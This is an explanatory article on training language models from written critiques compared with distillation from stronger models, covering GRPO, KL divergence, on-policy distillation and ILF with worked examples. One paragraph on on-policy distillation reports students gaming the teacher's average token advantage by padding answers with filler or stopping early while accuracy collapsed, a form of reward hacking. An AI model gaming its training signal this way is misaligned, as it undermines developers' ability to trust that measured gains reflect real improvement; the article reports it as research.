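# Training language models on written critiques, and how this differs from imitating a stronger model

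## Rewards, demonstrations and critiques as training signals

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it further for particular work such as answering questions or writing programs. In this later training, they need a way to show the model what a good answer is. They can supply good answers for it to copy, score each of its own answers with a number, or have someone write down what was wrong with an answer.

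People teach each other largely through critiques, but critiques are awkward to use as training material. A model can't simply copy a critique as it would a demonstrated answer, or maximise it as it would a numerical reward. Methods for training on critiques all borrow from these two approaches.

### Copying answers and scoring answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts together with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, and π for the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each next token a probability. Training lowers this sum:

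loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The policy therefore changes most where its prediction was furthest from the example. A person or another model wrote all of the text.

In reinforcement learning the policy writes the text itself. It samples a complete answer, called a rollout, and a checker returns a scalar reward: a single number for the whole thing, often 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the resulting update, the policy gradient, to what is essentially one line:

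change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The ∇ term is the direction to move the model's weights to make token yₜ more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the rollout did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same formula, with A set to 1 for every token and with tokens from another source instead of the policy's own.

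The baseline is there to take noise out of the training. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of about the same size to predict it, which costs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward instead:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)

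Suppose the policy tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes these advantages to 1.73 and −0.58. Lambert notes that this division gives more weight to problems on which nearly all the rollouts get the same reward, and some later versions leave it out.

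Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the sound steps in a failed attempt lose probability along with the mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that incorrectly answers an arithmetic question with 21. Training makes that rollout less likely, without indicating whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

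If all four attempts fail, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the group under GRPO, even though it has already generated four answers. Four correct answers also give advantages of 0, but in that case there was less to learn. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a group contributes only if its rewards differ.

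All-wrong groups are common. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, chance of failing all sixteen attempts. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with sixteen rollouts per question. Nearly 45% of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. Their remedy, which needs no outside information, penalises confident wrong answers more than less confident ones, so that sixteen failures no longer count the same. This steers the policy away from its most likely mistakes but doesn't show what would have been right.

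### Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs or the token probabilities of a teacher model, usually a stronger one. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the text. Sometimes the developer has only that text, and then the method is supervised fine-tuning with a machine as the author. With access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, the student can learn from the near misses as well. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that training on those probabilities comes to the same thing as minimising a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

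KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

The measure is zero when the two agree, and it is not symmetric. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a teacher that gives each of them 0.5, and a student that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL puts the teacher in the place of P:

0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

Reverse KL puts the student there:

0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64

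If the student gave the second token zero probability, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only 0.69. If the teacher instead assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the two values swap and reverse KL is larger. Forward KL is therefore large when the student gives too little probability to something the teacher might write, and reverse KL is large when the student writes something the teacher would be unlikely to write. A student too small to match its teacher exactly will spread its probability thinly under forward KL and concentrate it on one likely option under reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls these behaviors mode-covering and mode-seeking.

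Off-policy distillation trains the student only on situations that the teacher encounters. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely. In the worst case, as Song and Zheng recount from older work on imitation, a small error rate ε on the teacher's text can lead to a cumulative error of order εT² over T steps.

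On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student generate the text. The teacher then computes its own probability for each of the student's tokens. In the version Thinking Machines describes, a token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. A token that the student assigned probability 0.8 and the teacher assigned 0.1 gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. Each token therefore has its own advantage, whereas GRPO uses one for the whole rollout.

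These grades measure agreement with the teacher, which is not quite the same as correctness. Thinking Machines give the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it followed from everything before it.

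Whether training is on-policy depends only on whether the student wrote the text it is continuing. The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice, and researchers have tried most combinations of the two.

### What a critique contains and who writes it

A critique is text about what is wrong with a particular answer, where the error is, or how to fix it. The critic who writes it can be a person, such as a user who complains or a paid annotator, or an AI model acting as a judge. The critic can also be a program, since compilers and software tests have produced this kind of text for decades. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places critiques between rewards and demonstrations, because they carry more information than a number and are easier to produce than a full worked answer.

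The source of a critique affects how far to trust it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), points out that a model criticising its own work has the same blind spots it had when doing the work. A tool's report is accurate, but the model can still misread the cause of a failure, and tools exist only for tasks that a program can check.

Critiques also vary in detail. The least detailed only marks the answer as wrong, which gives no more information than a reward of 0. A more useful critique locates the error. For example, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) includes an error report from a coding task that identifies a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. A critic can also name the requirement that the answer breaks, or propose a repair. A critic who writes out the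 whole corrected answer has produced a demonstration.

### Four routes from a critique to a weight update

Hübotter and colleagues give a small example that applies to all four. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A developer could add that comment to the prompt and ask again, and a competent model would probably comply. But users want a good answer the first time, without a critic's help, so training has to use the comment to update the weights.

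The oldest and simplest way to train on a critique is to imitate the revision it leads to. The policy generates a new answer from the prompt, its own attempt and the critique. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the policy to produce that new answer from the original prompt alone. Usually, the training data includes only revisions that pass some check.

Rewarding the revision begins in the same way, but the developer scores each new answer and uses the score as an advantage when training the model on the original prompt, again without the comment. This makes good revisions more likely and bad ones less likely. Song and colleagues show that imitating only the correct revisions is a special case in which the advantage is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so failed revisions have no effect on training.

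A developer can also do without a revision and let the critique reshape token-level credit. The policy goes over its first attempt again with the comment in view, and each token's advantage is the change in its probability:

Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, critique, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose the token that makes the function run up to n has a probability of 0.6 without the comment in context and 0.15 with it. Its advantage is log(0.15/0.6), or −1.39. A token that is equally likely either way gets 0. This is on-policy distillation with a self-teacher, which is the same policy with the comment added to its context.

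The remaining method compresses the critique into a score, which is easy to produce in bulk but loses the explanation. A judge reads the answer, may write out its reasons, and gives a number that is used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the critique's wording they keep. Some keep the critique in full, some use it only to choose which answers to train on, some reduce it to a score for each step of the reasoning, and preference methods keep one number for a comparison of two answers.

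One idea lies outside these routes. Song and colleagues also train the policy to predict the words of the critique itself, in which case the critic is the author of the training text. Otherwise authorship divides up like this:

| Signal | Who writes the tokens the policy trains on | What multiplies each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | The same weight throughout |
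| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | The same weight, or the teacher's probabilities |
| Scalar reward (GRPO) | The policy | One number per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The policy | The teacher's probability for each token |
| Imitating the revision | The policy, after reading the critique | The same weight, for revisions that pass the filter |
| Rewarding the revision | The policy, after reading the critique | The revision's score against a baseline |
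| Reshaping token-level credit | The policy, before any critique | The change in each token's probability |
| Compressing into a score | The policy, before any critique | One number per rollout, from the judge |

All four routes can extract a training signal from a group in which every attempt is wrong, which explains much of the interest in them. Imitation and reward each need only one successful revision. Token-level credit is nonzero wherever the comment changes a token's probability, and a judge can give different marks to different failed attempts. All of this depends on the policy being able to use the comment, or on the judge's marks reflecting real differences in quality.

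### Reasoning that only the teacher could have produced

A student can copy a line of reasoning in training and still be unable to produce it later, because the reasoning depends on abilities, habits or information that only the teacher has. Such teacher-specific reasoning gets into training in two ways.

In distillation, the teacher is a different model from the student. It may know facts the student doesn't, or do in one step what takes the student five. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that distillation succeeds only if the two models have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher offers capabilities that are new to the student. These conditions partly conflict, since a teacher with more to offer often thinks differently from the student.

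The other is privileged context, meaning information that the teacher is given during training but the student won't have in use. Here teacher and student can be the same model. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off failed attempts by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at various points and had the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 37% of the time on its own, 77% with a reference solution in view, and 32% with the solution to an unrelated problem, so the advantage came from the content of the reference solution.

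Hossain and colleagues also prove that a student trained towards such a teacher with forward KL can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the contexts the teacher might have had, and that some of the loss always remains. Suppose the reference solution uses algebra half the time and geometry the other half, and the student can't tell which from the problem. At the word where the two methods diverge, the teacher is certain each time. The student's best prediction is 0.5 for each, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains. This is harmless if both methods work. But if the teacher's next token is a result it has read in the solution, the same averaging trains the student to guess.

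A critique is privileged context too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, ranks such information by how far it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise what it should have worked out. By that standard, a line number is safer than a repair, and a repair is safer than a full answer. Even "Don't include n" reveals something about the expected solution that the prompt doesn't, since most readers would take "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n. The student can still learn the critic's rule if the critic makes the same demand every time, because the average prediction is then that rule. If the demand varies between tasks for reasons the prompt doesn't show, the student has to guess.

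## Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces

A common way to improve a small model's reasoning is to train it to reproduce a stronger model's traces, the step-by-step reasoning the stronger model writes before each answer. This method is simple and works well, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether training on critiques is worthwhile.

### The recipe

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large reasoning model with GRPO and then used it to train smaller ones. DeepSeek gathered problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, sampled several attempts at each from a checkpoint of the large model, and kept only the correct ones. A program could check many of the answers, and an older model judged the rest against reference answers. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That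 left about 600,000 traces, most thousands of tokens long, to which DeepSeek added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

The rest of the method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes over the 800,000 examples. It did no reinforcement learning on them. The smallest then solved 28.9% of AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, with one attempt per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not write long traces, solved 9.3%. The model with 32 billion parameters (32B) solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

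DeepSeek also trained the same 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and it reached 47.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised that to 60.0%, still below the distilled model's score from a single attempt. Greater consistency therefore doesn't fully explain the distilled model's lead, although a majority vote would miss any solution that the other model found only rarely. The comparison also leaves out the reinforcement learning needed to train the teacher first.

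### Why earlier imitation had disappointed

Two years earlier, imitating a stronger model had looked unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, which they collected mainly from public websites. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. In one example, the best imitator explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was wrong throughout.

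Imitation worked much better when it was limited to a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, and a model fine-tuned on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark.

DeepSeek's data came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the 2023 data. Most of it covered a few subjects with checkable answers, and it included the working as well as the final answer. The student models were also stronger to begin with. Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that broad imitation would need either far more and better data or a more capable base model, and DeepSeek's results are consistent with that.

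### What the reasoning text contributes

DeepSeek changed all these things at once, so its results can't show how much the reasoning itself contributed. A more direct test comes from web agents, models that operate websites by clicking and typing. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 invented tasks on six websites and kept the 2,322 attempts that the same model judged successful. Fine-tuning on these raised a 9B Qwen model's success rate on WebArena, a set of 381 human-written test tasks, from 31.0% to 41.5%, compared with 51.2% for Gemini.

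Lù and Reddy then deleted the teacher's reasoning from the training data but kept its actions. The student reached only 33.6%, so about three quarters of the gain had depended on the reasoning. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters was worse than deleting it. The student scored 31.0%, no better than without any training, and with a 250-character limit it scored 26.8%. Presumably it had learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

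Training on all the attempts, including the failures, gave 37.0% despite the extra data. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, the student scored 24.4%. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher hid more of its reasoning and wrote down a summary, which left the student less to learn from, but they did not test this directly. With 381 tasks, the drop from 41.5% to 33.6% amounts to thirty tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

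### When the student leaves the teacher's path

Song and Zheng put the worst case for off-policy distillation at εT², and a simple example shows why. Suppose a student writes 1,000 tokens, with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of making a mistake the teacher never made. It has roughly a 10% chance of making such a mistake somewhere in the answer. If it can't recover, because none of its training started from such a position, everything after the mistake is also wrong, which is 500 tokens on average. The expected number of wrong tokens is therefore about 50. If the student could recover, only the mistaken token would be wrong, and the expected number would be 0.1.

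Reasoning traces are probably less vulnerable than this suggests. DeepSeek's traces include passages where the teacher stops to recheck a step, so the student trains on some examples of recovering from mistakes. But those are the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker model will make others.

On-policy distillation trains the student to continue after its own mistakes, since the teacher also grades the tokens that follow them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, trained students on a mixture of their own text and text from other sources. Thinking Machines later reproduced the version used for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning requires. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used the method in training and reported substantial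 gains.

However, distillation may not require collecting new answers as the student changes. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, had each student answer the training problems once, before training, and reused those answers throughout. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. For example, a 4B Qwen3 student with a 30B teacher went from 18.3% to 57.4% on recent competition problems with the reused answers, and to 44.9% with fresh ones. The teacher scored 62.1%.

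Fresh answers helped only when the two models already favored nearly the same tokens. In other pairs, the student's answers tended to get longer during training and to include text the teacher would never have written. Zhao and colleagues argue that the teacher's grades become unreliable on such text. If so, unfamiliar text can be a problem for the teacher as well as the student. Even so, in the two pairs where they tried it, training on the teacher's answers did worse than training on the original student's.

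### Why a stronger teacher can teach worse

A student model can learn more from a teacher with lower test scores. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares two teachers for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which had not yet been trained for particular tasks. One teacher was Alibaba's released Qwen3-4B with its long thinking turned off. The researchers made the other by applying GRPO directly to the base version of the 4B model. The GRPO-trained teacher scored slightly lower on competition mathematics, but the student learned more from it.

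They explain this by the overlap between the teacher's and student's predictions, measured as the share of tokens that appear on both models' lists of most likely tokens at each point in the student's answer. The lower-scoring teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start. The other teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's accuracy never did. Across successful runs, overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failing runs it hardly changed.

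A second experiment used distillation to train a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had already improved. The teacher was the same model from before the improvement, and the student lost nearly all its gains. The researchers then replaced the teacher with a 7B model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student. The student fell to the same level as with the first teacher. The 7B model reasoned the way the student had before reinforcement learning, and the student learned that way of reasoning from it despite the teacher's higher score.

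In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base student, Qwen3-1.7B, with each of four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4B model with extra GRPO training, gave by far the worst result, leaving the student at around 2% on AIME 2025. The best teacher was a 1.7B model with the same extra training. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which a GRPO-trained 4B model was a good teacher. The results probably differ because the earlier teacher's GRPO training started from a base model, like the student, whereas Wang and colleagues started from a finished model.

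To diagnose these failures, they define a measure called informativeness. Take the token advantages, which are negative wherever the teacher finds a token less likely than the student does, average them over each answer, and then compare right and wrong answers:

informativeness = average advantage in correct rollouts − average advantage in incorrect rollouts

If correct rollouts average −0.2 and incorrect ones −0.5, informativeness is 0.3, and the teacher discourages wrong answers more than right ones. If the two averages are swapped, informativeness is −0.3, and training discourages right answers more than wrong ones. Informativeness stayed negative throughout training for the strongest teacher. For the teacher that worked best, it started negative and rose above zero, and the student's accuracy rose sharply late in training. Wang and colleagues studied only four teachers and tracked informativeness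 during training, so the measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

They also found that some students learned to raise the average advantage the teacher assigned to their tokens without improving their answers. For example, a wrong answer of 500 tokens whose advantages add up to −100 has an average of −0.2. Adding 1,500 tokens of harmless filler with advantages near zero raises the average to −0.05. Some students learned to do this, and their answers grew until they hit the length limit. Others learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. In both cases the average advantage rose while accuracy collapsed, which makes this a form of reward hacking even though no reward model was involved. Limiting the size of extreme token advantages largely prevented it.

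### What the student learns

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether teachers pass on solutions in on-policy distillation. If they did, a teacher that couldn't solve the training problems would be useless. For each student, the researchers used two teachers, one with extra reinforcement learning and one trained by much the same recipe as the student. They selected 7,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had failed and 7,000 that both had solved. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

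| Student | Teacher | Gain from problems both teachers failed | Gain from problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | The same model after more reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on mathematics | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Whether the teachers could solve the problems made almost no difference. "Failed" means that one attempt went wrong, so the teachers might have solved some of the failed problems on another try. But R1-Distill-7B had solved every problem in its second set, and its traces still didn't improve the student. The useful teacher in the first row was no bigger than its student.

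Yang and colleagues think the student learns, in part, when not to commit to a single next token. In one of their examples, the student continues with "point" where the teacher divides its probability between "let" and "suppose", either of which would open a new line of reasoning. They measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. In successful runs, the student's entropy came to rise and fall with the teacher's. To test whether this helped cause the improvement, they built artificial teachers that combined one model's token preferences with another's pattern of entropy. The pattern from a successful teacher was enough to improve the student.

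DeepSeek still had good reason to remove wrong answers, because a student fine-tuned on traces copies the teacher's errors along with everything else. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only grades the student's output, and a teacher that generally reasons well can grade usefully even on a problem it would get wrong.

There is also some evidence that on-policy distillation mostly brings out what the student could already do. Wang and colleagues let their models try each problem up to 1,024 times. The distilled students did much better than the base model with few attempts, but the base model nearly caught up with many. This doesn't prove that the students learned nothing new, since a model can get some answers right by luck in a thousand tries, but it suggests that much of the benefit was in finding, in fewer attempts, solutions the base model could already reach.

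Fine-tuning on traces can go further, because it trains the student on text that it would never have written. It is also more likely to teach steps that make sense only for the teacher. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well students could follow a teacher's reasoning by showing them the first 25%, 50% or 75% of 1,000 correct solutions and having them finish each one. A 0.6B model reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, a 1.7B model 85.5% and a 4B model 91.9%. Most of the improvement came on the half that the smallest model found hardest, where success rose from 48.0% to 84.8%. If a student fails when shown a quarter of a solution but succeeds when shown three quarters, it can finish the calculation but is missing an earlier step.

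Small students also gained the most from seeing the teacher's token probabilities. Li and colleagues paired each student with the next larger Qwen3 model and trained it with reverse KL on correct solutions. On a set of competition problems, the 0.6B student gained 4.3 points and the 1.7B student 2.6, while the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost a point. They argue that the probabilities show a student which other continuations would have been acceptable, and that this matters most when the student can't follow the exact solution it was given. Even the 4B model's 91.9% measures only its ability to finish a good solution, and in use it will also have to start one.

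Together, these experiments suggest that a student model mainly learns habits of reasoning, such as when to check a step or keep considering an alternative. The student can use these habits without the teacher if they build on what it already does. If the habits are too different from what the student already does, a better teacher may not help at all.

### What each method needs from the teacher

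Fine-tuning on traces requires only text, whereas on-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for every token of an answer the student wrote. The standard form of on-policy distillation also assumes that the two models share a vocabulary. Companies that sell access to a proprietary model usually hide its token probabilities, as Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023, so in practice on-policy distillation suits developers who own the teacher or can download its weights. All the 2026 on-policy distillation experiments described here used downloadable models.

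Companies have also restricted the text. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, reported that providers commonly withheld their models' traces or showed only a short summary to prevent unauthorised distillation. This also makes it harder for ordinary users to follow and check the reasoning. Ding and colleagues instead proposed rewriting the traces before anyone sees them, removing remarks such as "hmm" and "wait" and putting each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. Most people in a small survey found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. The rewriting made distillation less effective but did not stop it. A 32B student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the originals.

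## Fine-tuning on answers revised after feedback

A developer can have someone comment on a model's own attempt, then train the model on the corrected version instead of on a stronger model's traces. The best-known early method is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which a group based mainly at New York University developed between 2022 and 2024. The models in those experiments are several generations old, so the absolute scores matter less than the comparisons.

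### How ILF works

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) trains the policy to imitate revisions. A person comments on the policy's answer, a model samples several revisions, and a scorer picks the one that best incorporates the comment. The policy is then fine-tuned on the chosen revisions, and the cycle can repeat with the new policy's answers.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The first program sorts the list and adds the first three entries, which gives the wrong sum if the list contains a zero or a negative number. The feedback points this out, and the revised program has one new line that removes those numbers before sorting. Because the prompt already included the word "positive",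 the policy could in principle learn to avoid this mistake without a critic.

### Which models could use a comment

This method fails if the model ignores the feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could follow feedback on a task that a program could mark. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and had models remove one to three particular words while leaving the rest unchanged, counting only exact matches as correct. The largest GPT-3 model, Davinci (175 billion parameters), succeeded 38.5% of the time. Curie (roughly 6.7 billion) managed 8.7%, and the two smallest models about 1%. Versions trained to follow instructions did no better overall. Given these results, the researchers used only the 175B models for their later work on summaries.

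That threshold was specific to those models and to prompting without further training. In the coding experiments, CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1B-parameter model, at first repaired its programs in only 2.0% of attempts, even with a comment and a worked example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on human-written repairs for 44 tasks, it succeeded in 19% of attempts. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed that newer small models can make good use of extra information in the prompt even without such training.

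The content of the comments mattered too. Before fine-tuning, CodeGen repaired 13.8% of programs at least once in ten attempts. When the researchers shuffled the comments, so that each program came with a comment about a different program, the figure fell to 4.0%.

### Results on code

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners, each with three tests. Annotators commented only on tasks where CodeGen had failed thirty times out of thirty. A copy of CodeGen, fine-tuned on the 44 repairs, then wrote revisions for 128 other tasks. It produced at least one program that passed the tests for 61% of them, which left 78 programs for training the policy. The researchers also trained the model on other solutions to compare the results on 100 test tasks:

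| Programs used for fine-tuning | Success rate with one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| ILF revisions | 36% |
| Revisions by InstructGPT, using its own comments | 19% or 25% |

The improvement from 22% to 36% that Chen and colleagues report is relative to a model fine-tuned on MBPP's solutions. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, the gain is 10 points. The lead over human-written repairs is only three points, which could easily be noise with 100 test tasks.

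Training CodeGen on corrected versions of its own programs helped, but training it on MBPP's solutions didn't, even though those solutions were correct. The annotators had changed as little as possible in each program, so even the human-written repairs stayed close to what CodeGen would write. MBPP's solutions included more programs to which CodeGen assigned very low probability. In distillation experiments, student models also learned more from teachers whose predictions overlapped with their own.

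InstructGPT, an OpenAI model used in place of the human annotators, wrote poor critiques. Of the fifty comments the researchers read, some praised faulty programs or were irrelevant. Its comments addressed 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for those written by people. However, InstructGPT also wrote the revisions in this test, and these were often correct even when the comment was not, so the comments alone don't explain the low scores.

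Revised programs passed their tests less often when the comment covered more bugs. This may be because programs with many bugs are harder to fix, but the researchers suggest having the model deal with one point at a time.

### Results on summaries

Summaries can't be checked by running tests, so Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) relied on human judges in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They collected comments on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. Each comment described the summary's most important fault, and 77% concerned missing information. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 wrote the first summaries and five revisions of each. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't allow fine-tuning of the instruction-trained version.

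The judges compared each model's summaries with ideal summaries that the annotators had written. They preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time, and the summary from a model fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries 28.9% of the time. In a second round of judging, the figures were 36.0% and 35.4%. ILF therefore did about as well as training on the annotators' summaries, even though the judges rated those summaries well above the revisions.

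A third model, fine-tuned on the uncorrected first summaries, won 27.3% of the time. Its training was plain distillation from the instruction-trained model, which makes it a useful baseline. Together, the comments, revision and selection raised the win rate by only four percentage points.

ILF reached human level, with a win rate of 50.8%, only when combined with a reward model. The researchers trained the reward model on annotators' judgments of which of two summaries was better. At test time, the ILF model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. The same procedure gave 45.1% with the instruction-trained model and no ILF, so most of this success came from the annotators' comparisons and the extra attempts.

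Comparing two summaries was also faster, taking an annotator about a minute, while writing a comment took three minutes and writing an ideal summary took only slightly longer. Comments save more effort when the full answer is hard to write, as a long program is compared with a 48-token summary.

The 2022 experiment's win rate of 51% from only 100 comments had looked more impressive, but it was measured against summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which annotators' summaries beat 72% of the time. The researchers had also written the comments themselves, often describing what the summary should contain. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the 2023 model did worse than the instruction-trained model it was learning from.

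### Why the selection step matters

Scheurer and colleagues show that ILF can be understood as Bayesian inference, which starts with prior probabilities and updates them on evidence. Here the prior is the policy, and the evidence is that the answer is good:

p(y | x, good) ∝ π(y | x) × p(good | x, y)

The aim is to train the policy towards this updated distribution, the posterior. Sampling from it directly is impractical if the policy rarely writes a good answer, and on the coding tasks CodeGen had written none in thirty attempts. Comments make good answers easier to find. Write y₀ for the first answer, f for the comment, y₁ for the revision and R for the scorer's rating. ILF then draws its training examples from

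q(y₁ | x) ∝ Σ π(y₀ | x) × p(f | x, y₀) × π(y₁ | x, y₀, f) × exp(βR)

where the sum runs over possible first answers and comments. The first three factors describe how a revision comes about: the policy answers, a person comments, and the model revises. The last factor gives more weight to revisions with higher ratings. Fitting the policy to samples from q is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and repeating the two steps is a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation.

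The constant β controls how strict the selection is. Suppose two equally likely revisions have ratings of 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 1, the better one gets 57% of the weight, since e^0.9 is 2.46 and e^0.6 is 1.82. With β = 10 it gets 95%, and its share approaches 100% as β grows without limit. ILF uses this limit, which amounts to keeping only the best revision.

The derivation assumes that the comments are informative and that the ratings reflect the quality of the answers. If the ratings are inaccurate, the method can train the policy on poor answers as if they were good. Without selection, four out of five of the CodeGen revisions used for training would have been wrong programs.

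Each step had a smaller effect on summaries. Judges preferred a revision to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9% with a comment, and 69.1% when a scorer also picked the best of five. Much of the improvement therefore came from having a second try.

The instruction-trained model scored the revisions. The researchers asked it in five different wordings whether each revision was an improvement that used the comment, and averaged the probability it gave to "Yes". The revision it scored highest beat a randomly chosen one 56.0% of the time. Their 2022 method, which picked the revision most similar in meaning to the comment, reached only 48.3% on the new data. Picking the longest revision did best, at 65.0%, probably because most of the comments were about something missing.

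A scorer that checks whether the model used the comment can also give its highest rating to the revision that most faithfully follows a mistaken comment. Software tests would reject that revision. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their input may learn to follow even mistaken ones.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic used the same basic idea without human comments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They used a short list of written principles instead of human judgments about harm. Only the first of the method's two stages uses critiques to produce revisions.

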